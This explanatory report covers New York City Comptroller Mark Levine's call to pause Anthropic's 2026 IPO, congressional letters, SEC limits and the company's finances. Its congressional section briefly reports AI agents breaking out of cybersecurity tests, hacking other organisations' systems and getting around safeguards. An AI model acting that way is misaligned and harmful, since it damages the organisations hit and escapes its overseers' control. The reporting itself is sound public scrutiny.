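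With the trustees' support, Levine could have refused to buy shares in the IPO, but this would hardly have worried Anthropic. If the funds had been planning to put 1% of their assets, or $3.3 billion, into a $100 billion offering, their refusal would have removed about 3% of the money, and the banks could probably have found other buyers.

The trustees could also have kept Anthropic out of the city's index investments. The spokesperson's word "automatically" is accurate only as long as the boards don't change their instructions. A pension system can tell its managers to follow an index but skip certain companies, and Lander said the city's systems had completed their divestment from owners of fossil fuel reserves. In the summer of 2026, Levine and the boards were looking for firms to run their index investments on contracts with an initial term of three years, according to the New York City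 Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine and Pension Boards Announce Search for Asset Managers*. That search was a convenient time to give new instructions.

Excluding Anthropic for, say, a year would have protected the city from an early collapse in the share price without needing Anthropic's agreement. The city would also have missed any gains, and trustees might reasonably have been unwilling to accept that when the company could become one of the largest in the index. Exclusion would not have helped prevent a catastrophe. But if Levine's main concern was that pension members would own the shares without choosing to, the trustees he already worked with were the people best able to help.

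That leaves Levine with persuasion. In February he said he would press US companies, both directly and through the firms that manage the city's money, by using the city's pension assets as leverage and joining forces with state treasurers. That month he also asked Palantir, a data analysis company that sells AI software, to conduct an independent human rights inquiry. In May he tried the joint approach with a company that was about to go public.

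### The letter to SpaceX in May

On 14 May 2026 Levine wrote to SpaceX's executives with Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller, and Marcie Frost, chief executive of CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees. Together they oversaw more than $1 trillion. Like Anthropic in October, SpaceX had not yet published its prospectus, so the three were responding to press reports about a confidential draft.

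They objected to how much control Elon Musk would have. He would hold shares with extra votes indefinitely, and he could in effect veto his own dismissal as chief executive. Shareholders with a complaint would have to go to private arbitration instead of court, and Texas law would make it harder for them to sue on the company's behalf. Levine said the structure made it "nearly impossible to ensure strong safeguards are in place" (New York City Comptroller, *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost Raise Alarm*, 2026).

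The three asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least set a date on which the extra votes would end. They wanted most of its directors to be independent and different people to serve as chair and chief executive. They also asked SpaceX to drop compulsory arbitration, have an independent committee review deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies, and arrange a meeting with management.

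SpaceX did not give way on the main point. On 9 June, in the week of the listing, Levine still said of Musk's control that "there's no precedent for this" (Raimonde, Schwartzkopff and Marsh, 2026, *NYC Pensions Boss Says SpaceX’s Disregard for Shareholders Has ‘No Precedent’*). He accepted that founders in general now wanted more control, but thought Musk had gone far beyond the others. Investors were desperate to buy the shares anyway, and SpaceX raised a record sum.

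| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the letter | 14 May 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Who wrote | Levine, DiNapoli and Frost | Levine |
| Assets they oversaw | More than $1 trillion | About $330 billion |
| Main concern | Musk's control and weak shareholder rights | Safety, governance and the pace of development |
| Request | Specific changes to votes, the board, arbitration and related deals | A pause until the company had fully addressed the risks |
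| Time until the listing | About four weeks | About five weeks |
| Known response | SpaceX listed with Musk's control in place | Anthropic contacted Levine, then listed on 19 November |

Levine's letter to Anthropic seemed less likely to succeed than the requests officials made to SpaceX in May. SpaceX could have met most of those requests by rewriting a few legal documents, and the officials oversaw three times as much money as Levine, but they still failed to get the change they wanted most. In October Levine made a larger and vaguer request on his own. Buyers who had accepted Musk's terms in June were unlikely to turn down Anthropic's shares because a pension official asked the company to wait.

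Levine could accuse Anthropic of inconsistency, which gave him one advantage he had largely lacked with SpaceX. Musk had never presented SpaceX as a company that shareholders should be able to control. Anthropic presented itself as unusually careful, and a month before the letter, Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down. The accusation could hurt Anthropic with its employees and customers, even if investors ignored it.

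### Contact with Anthropic and the November warning

Anthropic responded quickly. Levine said on 16 October that he had been in contact with the company, 金融界 reported. Anthropic made the first contact, according to a post on X cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). The article gave no outcome.

The contact is weak evidence of whether Anthropic was considering a pause. A company about to list has good reasons to return a call from someone who advises on $330 billion, and securities law discourages it from arguing its case in the press. Talking to Levine required little of Anthropic, but it was roughly what he and his co-signatories had asked of SpaceX in May when they requested a meeting.

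Levine renewed his warning in early November. *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026), published by the Emirati newspaper البيان on 2 November, reported that he still wanted Anthropic to address safety and governance before proceeding with the listing. The headline's focus on weaker shareholder rights is weak evidence that his position had moved closer to his complaint about SpaceX, because the article was compiled from news agencies and contains no new quotation from him or list of reforms.

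By then the prospectus was public. In it, Anthropic warned that AI might cause large-scale harm and said it might slow or stop developing its technology if it concluded that the risks exceeded the available safeguards. This met part of Levine's October request, since the company had openly described the dangers to potential investors, but he had also asked it to deal with those dangers.

The promise to stop if necessary also shows a conflict between the two things Levine wanted. If Anthropic kept that promise, the public might be safer, but shareholders could lose a great deal of money. In May he had wanted ordinary shareholders to have more power over the person running the company. At Anthropic, more power for shareholders could lead to either more caution or less. Pension funds that own a slice of the whole economy have good reason to prefer caution, as the figures above suggest, while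 investors who hold only Anthropic might push it to release models faster. A call for better governance needs to specify who should gain power and who should lose it, but the accounts of Levine's letter don't include those details.

Anthropic listed on 19 November without the pause Levine had asked for. If FTSE Russell added it to the Russell 3000 as quickly as its new rules allowed, the city's pension funds became shareholders within days, unless the trustees had told their managers to exclude it. Levine's office could then vote the funds' shares and put proposals to other shareholders, which it could not do in October.

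## Members of Congress and others who pressed the company

Several other people and groups pressed Anthropic that autumn, but only some wanted the IPO delayed. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked for a postponement. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked questions and wanted answers before the listing. Three House Democrats wrote on the same day as Warren, but about safety incidents at five AI companies, not the IPO.

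| Sender | Date in 2026 | Sent to | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC Investment Group | September | Anthropic | Delay the IPO |
| Mark Levine | 14 October | Anthropic | Pause the IPO |
| SOC Investment Group | From 21 October | Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley | Postpone the IPO |
| Elizabeth Warren | 27 October | Anthropic | Answer questions by 3 November |
| Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin | 27 October | Five AI companies | List safety incidents by 11 November, then report new ones quickly |
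| SOC Investment Group | 10 November | Prospective investors | Be cautious |

### Warren's questions

Warren was the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the SEC. She wrote to Dario Amodei shortly after Anthropic published its prospectus, and the committee's Democrats released the letter the next day. The Chinese technology site DoNews summarised it in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨亮, 2026). Warren was deeply worried by the risks Anthropic had described in the prospectus, and she asked about safety and money.

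Warren asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with what its models could do. The prospectus said the company might slow down or stop if the risks exceeded the safeguards, so Anthropic presumably had some way of comparing the two, and Warren was in effect asking for the result. She also asked how raising money through a listing would affect the risks, whereas Levine had assumed that the timing of the IPO mattered for safety.

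Her financial questions began with spending commitments that Anthropic could not cancel. Most are for computing capacity, which the company must pay for even if customers leave. These commitments also bear on safety, although the summary of the letter doesn't include this point. If Anthropic withdrew a dangerous model, it would lose the revenue from that model but still owe the same amount for computing capacity, so larger commitments would make a withdrawal harder to afford.

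She also asked about Anthropic's ties to large technology companies, some of which invest in it, sell it computing capacity and pay it for Claude. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in Anthropic, which then spends the money on the investor's data centres. If the cloud company also buys $2 billion worth of Claude for its own products, Anthropic's revenue rises by $2 billion, but the sale is little indication of whether customers without a stake in Anthropic would pay as much. Warren therefore asked how much of the revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to Anthropic.

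That number would have helped the investors arguing about the $1.5 trillion valuation, since they disagreed mostly about growth. But it depends on who counts as a customer. When a bank buys Claude through Amazon, an Anthropic investor, the money comes from the bank. Anthropic could have counted such sales as independent or as tied to an investor, and the choice might have changed the number by billions of dollars.

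### Answers, not a delay

Warren was hostile to Anthropic's listing, and Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026) makes her sound like an opponent of it. But her letter asked for something milder than she had asked for in June, when SpaceX was about to list. In June, she urged Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC, to delay SpaceX's IPO, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026). She objected to SpaceX's valuation, its governance and the changes to index fund rules, which she thought would expose small investors and retirees while enriching insiders.

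In October she wrote to the company instead of the regulator. She gave it a week to reply, which is short given that she asked for a breakdown of revenue by type of customer. Her deadline of 3 November was 16 days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company could have answered every question and still listed on time.

Neither Anthropic nor Warren appears to have published a reply. On 2 November, the day before the deadline, Anthropic amended its prospectus, which listed at least $582 billion in non-cancellable commitments to five suppliers. This partly answered one of Warren's questions, but her question probably didn't prompt the amendment, since companies routinely add their latest quarter's figures before a listing. Anthropic also had a legal reason to use the prospectus rather than a letter, because it would have had to give investors any important figure it sent Warren that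 the prospectus lacked.

Any private reply from Anthropic did not reassure Warren. On the day of the listing, Common Dreams' *Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial System'* (2026) reported that she and other critics thought trouble at Anthropic might spread through the global financial system. Her earlier questions suggest one way this could happen. If Anthropic could not pay for the computing capacity it had ordered, its suppliers would lose revenue they were counting on, and the lenders who had financed the suppliers' data centres might lose money too.

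### The House Democrats and safety incidents

Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin were the senior Democrats on the House committees for energy and commerce, science, and the judiciary, respectively. They asked the five companies to list, by 11 November, every incident they had identified in which a model escaped control or got around its safeguards. They also asked the companies to report any later incident to the committees within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if it involved critical infrastructure such as power or water supplies. Pallone's news release, as distributed by Targeted News Service, mentioned the 48-hour request in its headline and described the recipients as leading frontier AI companies.

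The request followed from the summer's incidents. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) describes letters that 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, sent in August to ask how Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had broken out of cybersecurity tests and hacked into other organisations' systems. The October letter went further by asking for continuous reporting, which would let Congress learn about an incident before the company had decided how to describe it in public.

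Neither the law nor the letter obliged the companies to report to these committees. But if Anthropic had sent Congress a full list on 11 November, eight days before the listing, and the committees had published it, investors could have compared it with the risks in the prospectus. There is no sign that this happened.

Anthropic also faced pressure from a Republican, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reported on 5 October that Moreno had written to Amodei accusing him of an "alarmist approach" to AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company had warned in its prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on safety. That warning fits Moreno's letter better than Warren's, since he objected to the position itself, while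 she wanted to know whether the company's practice matched it.

### Others who wanted the listing stopped or delayed

SOC Investment Group had asked for a delay about a month before Levine did. Its reason was safety, according to the Investing.com report *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. When Anthropic continued with its plans, SOC published a letter on 21 October urging Goldman Sachs to postpone the IPO. Similar letters to JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley followed.

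Writing to the banks made some sense. They can be sued over a misleading prospectus unless they can show that they investigated it properly, so they have reason to take a warning seriously. But they earn nothing from an IPO that doesn't take place. A 1% fee on a $100 billion sale, for example, would be $1 billion, and a bank that withdrew would lose its share to the others.

On 10 November SOC Investment Group published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. This one did not ask for a delay. The listing was nine days away, and SOC had probably concluded that only buyers might still listen.

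SOC had also criticised SpaceX, on different grounds. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC questioned the accounts of xAI, which SpaceX had bought in a deal valuing it at $250 billion. Many of xAI's staff had left around the time of the purchase, and SOC thought SpaceX should have examined whether xAI's assets had lost value as a result. SOC took that complaint to the SEC, which can require a company to correct its accounts but has no comparable power to make a company's AI models safer.

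No other state or city finance official appears to have joined Levine in public, including the two who had signed his letter to SpaceX. Financial interests may partly explain this. Hornstein reported in late October, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic's listing. A listing lets a fund with a large private stake sell its shares, so its trustees might be unhappy with an official who tried to postpone it. New York City's stake was tiny, so Levine had little to lose by asking for a delay.

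Matt Scherer wanted the SEC to block the IPO altogether. He was a co-author of a report on how to protect the economy if the AI boom collapses, published by the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, made a financial argument and did not rely on the danger of the technology. Anthropic's compute commitments are in practice debts, he wrote, even though they are missing from its balance sheet, and it can pay them only if revenue keeps growing extraordinarily fast. He doubted that it would, for two main reasons:

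- Businesses may not be willing to pay for ever more expensive models.
- Rivals sell models of similar quality, so Anthropic would struggle to raise its prices, and its costs are too high for it to cut them.

If he was right, workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses. He also wrote that growth had "slowed to a crawl" over the summer. That is too strong for the whole quarter, in which revenue rose 47%, but it is closer to the truth for August and September if the July figure is reliable.

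Senator Bernie Sanders had made the strongest demand in August, when he told Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to pause development. The Next Web reported that he cited the companies' own safety commitments and a petition signed by more than 1,100 AI lab employees. A pause would directly slow the arrival of more dangerous models, which avoids the main weakness of Levine's request, but it would also have cost the company far more.

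Most of the pressure from safety campaigners came late. On 18 November, the day before the listing, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published the MisAnthropic Statement. The non-profit Center for AI Safety signed it and explained why in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first." Combs (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* that critics also thought the company had retreated from its promises on regulation. Protesters left messages outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

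According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the movement to speed up AI development. Jezos is unlikely to have signed out of a desire for more caution, so the signatures show wide distrust of Anthropic's image as the safe AI company but not agreement on what the company should do.

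### What the letters could compel

None of the letters obliged Anthropic to do anything, including reply. Only a committee can compel an answer, by issuing a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The majority party controls the committees, and in October 2026 Republicans held both houses, while all four senders were Democrats.

The Democrats could not schedule a hearing themselves. In June, Warren had to write to Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of her committee, to urge him to hold an additional hearing on AI with members of the administration (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing*, 2026). In August, Casar and his colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange for the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. The Next Web found that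 the summer's political activity had produced several letters but no hearing, subpoena or rule.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, the day answers to Warren were due, but would not take control until January 2027. Warren would then be in line to chair the Banking Committee, and Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin to chair theirs. Anthropic therefore had more reason to cooperate in November than in August, because the Democrats questioning it might soon be able to compel answers.

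However, a subpoena in January could not undo a share sale in November. If it revealed something damaging, the share price would fall after the public had bought. Investors who took the letters seriously therefore had a reason to offer less for the shares, even though the senders could not change the date.

### What the SEC could refuse

The SEC was the only federal body that could have held up the IPO directly. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it can issue a stop order if a registration statement misstates something important or leaves out something investors need to know, but not just because the price is high or the product is dangerous.

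The law gives the SEC some discretion over timing. A registration normally takes effect 20 days after the company files it, but companies usually waive that automatic date and ask the SEC to declare the registration effective on a day they choose. Before agreeing, the SEC must consider the public interest and the protection of investors, and a commission that wanted to delay an offering could refuse the request on those grounds. The company could then go back to the automatic 20 days, and the SEC would need grounds for a stop order to prevent the sale. Atkins's commission was unlikely to try this, because it wanted to make going public easier.

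Scherer found the spending commitments in the footnotes of the amended prospectus, so Anthropic had disclosed them, which seriously weakens his proposal. His other complaint, that nobody had formally audited the 2026 results, doesn't help much, because US rules allow a company to include unaudited figures for part of a year. He needed to show that the prospectus misled investors, but his evidence suggests that it described a very risky business to them.

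Safety campaigners had the same difficulty. The SEC could have acted if Anthropic had told investors that its models were safe while knowing otherwise. But the prospectus warned of the danger, so it was hard to argue that the company had hidden it from buyers.

State regulators could once block the sale of shares they considered too risky, as Massachusetts did in 1980 when it barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's IPO. In 1996 Congress took that power away for shares listed on a major national exchange, including Nasdaq, which Anthropic had chosen. States can still prosecute fraud, but they could not stop the sale of Anthropic's shares because they judged them a bad investment.

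## The case for going ahead with the listing

None of the critics could stop the sale, so the decision was Anthropic's. Its executives and supporters gave several reasons for going ahead, but mostly they argued for listing at some point, and gave fewer reasons why it had to be in November 2026.

In a letter on Anthropic's IPO website, the founders wrote that AI, if people manage it well, could speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. In the prospectus, the company called the spread of AI "one of the largest opportunities in history", according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance*. If the founders are right, slowing AI down means that some patients will die waiting for a cure. But postponing a share sale would harm those patients only if it left Anthropic short of money.

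### Money for computing power

On 4 June, three days after Anthropic sent the SEC its confidential draft, Daniela Amodei said that the cost of training models drives companies like Anthropic to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). Lior Prosor of the venture capital firm Deep33 also saw a financial case for the sale. In November he told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX*, that it would secure the capital Anthropic needed to "take full control of its destiny" and pay for its compute commitments. Rijo reported that these commitments came to $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus.

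However, Anthropic was not short of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Private investors had also shown that they could supply enormous sums. The May funding round brought in $65 billion, four-fifths as much as the IPO did, although Anthropic noted that large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of this. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, and that a private placement (a separate sale to selected investors) raised another $26 billion.

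Supporters can reply that $131 billion was only about 15% of the compute commitments, and that private money came on harder terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two examples in the contracts filed with the prospectus. The $42 billion in notes that cover rent on Broadcom chips carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. With yearly compounding, a $42 billion debt would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

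The company pays no interest on money it raises by selling shares to the public, and it never has to repay it. A listing also makes it easier for some investors to buy. US rules stop mutual funds from putting more than 15% of their assets into investments they can't readily sell. This limits how much fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, which both invested in the May round, can hold in private companies.

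These are good reasons for a company with Anthropic's spending plans to list eventually, but weaker reasons to reject a short pause, because Anthropic had enough cash to wait.

### Where the proceeds go

US rules require a company to list the main uses for the money it raises and roughly how much it will spend on each. A company with no specific plan can say so and give its general reasons for the sale.

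The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that existing holders were also selling shares and that the company would receive nothing from those sales. Holders offered only about 3% of the shares in the offering. If the $81.3 billion covers both groups in that proportion, holders received about $2.4 billion and Anthropic about $79 billion before fees. With the private placement, Anthropic took in roughly $105 billion, or just under 12% of its compute commitments.

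Anthropic will presumably spend much of the money raised on computing capacity, as Prosor expected. This doesn't show whether the sale makes AI more dangerous, because researchers testing a model's safety and engineers training its successor need the same chips. A critic of the sale would want to know how Anthropic divides its capacity between them, which can't be inferred from the sum raised.

### Leading in order to influence the others

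In November, Dario Amodei explained most fully why a company that fears AI should build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so it is not a fixed probability. He argued that several developers can build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, so a careful company can reduce the total risk by getting the others to copy its methods. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

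He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Competitors can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. He thinks any serious developer can influence competitors in these ways, but that the leader has the most influence, so Anthropic has a reason to stay at the frontier, which takes a great deal of money.

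Altman promised to copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's September essay, which is good evidence that the mechanism exists. But the promise required little of Altman, and Amodei obtained it with an essay while Anthropic was still private.

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field." Some safety researchers think this harm outweighs the good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed." His account is secondhand and doesn't include their reasons.

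The prospectus provides a better reason. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet Amodei, its chief executive, considered this the process most in need of limits, and in his November essay he proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement".

Anthropic could consistently use AI to help build AI up to some limit and want the law to hold everyone to the same limit. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But there will nearly always be a less careful rival, so the argument for staying at the frontier could justify continuing in almost any circumstances. That argument needs a stated condition under which Anthropic would give up its lead, just as Levine's request needed a stated condition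 for ending the pause.

### Pressure from shareholders

Someone could accept all of this and still think going public was a mistake. A listed company reports its results every quarter. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if managers make a safety decision that hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure them.

Suppose Anthropic holds back a new model for two months of extra tests, and that model would have brought in a fifth of the company's revenue. At the third quarter's level of revenue, the delay would cost about $2.3 billion, and shareholders would see the gap in the next report. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, therefore urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point in ABC News'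 *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

On the day of the listing, Amodei answered, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," and added that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing." The first statement is just a promise, but the second is somewhat persuasive because a company with an extra $105 billion can afford to lose $2.3 billion on a delayed model. Anthropic had also warned buyers in the prospectus that it might make investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*), so shareholders who wanted steady profits could hardly claim that the company had misled them.

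The best reply, though, is that staying private would not have freed Anthropic from this pressure. If it missed one of Google's revenue targets, it might lose funding it was counting on. Disappointed public shareholders can only complain, vote or sell, and the founders would hold a narrow majority of votes on most matters. A falling share price would put pressure on Anthropic mainly through its staff, whose wealth depends on that price.

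### Public accounts

Until 26 October, outsiders knew Anthropic's finances mostly through leaks. In June the research firm PitchBook subtitled its note on the company "Quality confirmed. Price pending." Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, set out what the prospectus would have to show to justify even the May valuation of $965 billion. When Anthropic published the prospectus, readers learned the size of its commitments, the interest on the Broadcom notes and the conditions on Google's money. A listed company must also keep reporting every quarter, and investors can sue if the reports are misleading.

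Critics should find this argument the most attractive, since Levine had asked for transparency. The objection is that the law requires a company to disclose only what matters to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company had written little about the risks to everyone else, and wanted AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought it had played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

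Chakravorti is right about the gap. If Claude harmed people who were not customers and the incident cost Anthropic $10 million, the loss would be about 0.06% of a quarter's revenue. Anthropic might not have to mention the incident in its financial reports unless it threatened the company's reputation or exposed a wider fault. But if Anthropic stayed private, it would not publish financial reports at all. Chakravorti has shown the need for another law, but not that the public would know more if the company stayed private.

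Some critics also accused Anthropic of hiding its disappointing third quarter by leaving the results out of the first public filing. Mowshowitz disagreed, because the filing came only 26 days after the quarter ended. He thought that was too soon to prepare full results to the required standard and expected them in the next amendment, where they appeared a week later.

The disclosure argument is weak against a delay of a few months, which its supporters tend to overlook. Most of the new information came with the October filing, and Anthropic could have published the prospectus and then waited, so outsiders would have lost little. They would have lost more from an indefinite delay, because the duty to keep reporting begins only when the registration takes effect.

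### A way for staff and early backers to sell

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its equity around the time of the listing, according to NPR. That averages nearly $44 million each, though early employees surely own far more than recent ones. Dina (2026) reported in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day.

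Private companies can arrange occasional share sales for their staff, as SpaceX did for years before it listed. But 10% of $232 billion is $23 billion, which is a lot to sell to private buyers at once. Charities also had an interest in the listing. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News. Recipients can sell listed shares much more easily than private ones.

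Early backers seem to have been in less of a hurry, given how few shares existing holders offered in the IPO itself.

Tallarita worried that so much wealth could influence how staff approach decisions about safety. Employees already owned the shares before the IPO, so the listing did not create this conflict of interest, but a price that changes every few seconds probably makes people think about it more. In the long run, a listing could reduce the conflict, because an engineer who has sold most of her shares and bought an index fund loses much less when she argues for delaying a model. However, staff had to keep at least 90% of their shares after the first day, so this benefit would come later than the harm.

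### Whether a pause would help rivals

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. His argument addresses Bernie Sanders's earlier request that the companies pause development, but not Levine's call to delay the IPO, because a company can postpone its IPO and keep training models.

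Postponing the IPO could still help rivals by letting them raise money from investors first. In June, analysts argued that the first company to list might have a decisive advantage because investors might not want two large AI offerings, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Kat Liu of IPOX, an IPO research firm, told Verdict that filing soon after SpaceX let Anthropic benefit from strong interest in AI "while the window remains favourable". Axios wrote that Anthropic's lead could be brief, particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI projects.

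By October the race to list first had lost most of its urgency, because OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027. Google was already public and could raise money whenever it liked. The remaining reason to hurry was the fear that the market would get worse. Technology shares were falling, and nobody could know whether it was better to sell quickly or wait for a recovery.

Critics also saw a contradiction in calling for a slowdown while raising money to build faster. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Amodei replied on CNBC on the day of the listing, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He compared AI's help in building AI to a device that lets someone who used to drive at 60 miles per hour drive at 200. He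 said Anthropic would drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models "in the right way."

But 90 is still 50% more than 60. By Amodei's own comparison, a company that paced itself would still be advancing faster than before, and would have plenty of use for more computing power. This fits his September essay, in which he wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so the charge of hypocrisy is too simple.

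It is harder to say what Anthropic would do if its rivals developed AI as fast as they could. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would not limit its pace unless the rest of the industry did. The new money can pay for more safety work if the other companies agree to limits, but if they refuse, Anthropic will probably spend it on keeping up, and the sale will have sped up the race.

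### What Anthropic could say before the sale

Anthropic said very little in public about the calls for delay, partly because the law limited what it could say. Congress wrote the Securities Act of 1933 so that investors would rely on a prospectus instead of publicity. A company may not offer its shares to the general public until it has filed a prospectus publicly, and a confidential draft is not enough. The SEC counts almost anything that might stir up interest in the shares as an offer. Lawyers call this time the quiet period, and milder restrictions continue after the filing.

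| Stage | Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic could do to promote the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until 26 October | Publish a short notice with prescribed contents; meet large institutions privately |
| After the public filing | From 26 October until the registration took effect | Speak to any investor; put written offers in the prospectus or in documents that meet SEC conditions |
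| After the registration took effect | Around the listing on 19 November | Complete the sale and use other written material alongside the final prospectus |

Anthropic's lawyers followed these rules closely in its two announcements. In June, Anthropic cited Rule 135, which lets a company mention a planned sale but not name the banks. In its October notice, Anthropic (2026) named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley only as places to get the prospectus, and warned that nobody could buy the shares yet.

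Publicity mistakes before an IPO can be expensive. Salesforce, a software company, had to delay its IPO in 2004 after its chief executive cooperated with a newspaper profile. The same year, Google added a magazine interview with its founders to its prospectus to limit the legal damage. Buyers in an unlawful offering have a year to demand their money back, so Anthropic might have had to refund investors if the price fell after an $81.3 billion sale.

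Anthropic's silence about the $2 trillion valuation, or about why it would not wait as Levine asked, is therefore weak evidence that it had no answer. An open letter explaining why the company was ready to list would have looked a lot like an advertisement for the shares. Private talks were safer, since the law allows meetings with large institutions such as the city's pension funds, and Anthropic did contact Levine. It could also answer critics in the prospectus, where it added text on AI safety on 2 November, according to Rijo.

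But the rules do not forbid a company from discussing its safety practices. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, when the strictest limits applied, and Anthropic announced METR's access the day after Levine's letter. The quiet period is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a safety question unanswered. An answer important enough to affect the share price belonged in the prospectus, and Anthropic could generally have given any other answer in public.

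## Whether revenue and costs could support the price

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it three times before the listing, so buyers could finally check the price against full accounts. The 2 November amendment matters most because it added third-quarter results, although the 2026 figures were unaudited.

### Revenue, profit and cash

Revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The net loss for 2025 was $41.97 billion, about nine times the year's revenue. The 2026 results in the table look just as odd. The table combines the first two quarters for net result and cash flow. Its figures for the first quarter's operating loss and the third quarter's cash flow come from subtracting one published total from another.

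| Period of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net result | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4,731 million | –$1,667 million | | |
| Second quarter | $11,555 million | +$974 million | | |
| First half | $16,286 million | –$693 million | –$80.7 billion | +$3.9 billion |
| Third quarter | $16,956 million | –$567 million | –$23.3 billion | +$2.7 billion |
| Nine months | $33,242 million | –$1,260 million | –$104.0 billion | +$6.6 billion |

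The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including costs that Anthropic doesn't pay in cash. The net result also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. Cash from operations counts only the cash that the business received and paid out.

Anthropic's operating results and cash flow had improved greatly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company made an operating loss of $2.1 billion and used $1.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2025, on revenue of about $1.2 billion. A year later it was close to breaking even and was generating cash for the first time.

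### Why the third quarter showed a $23.3 billion loss

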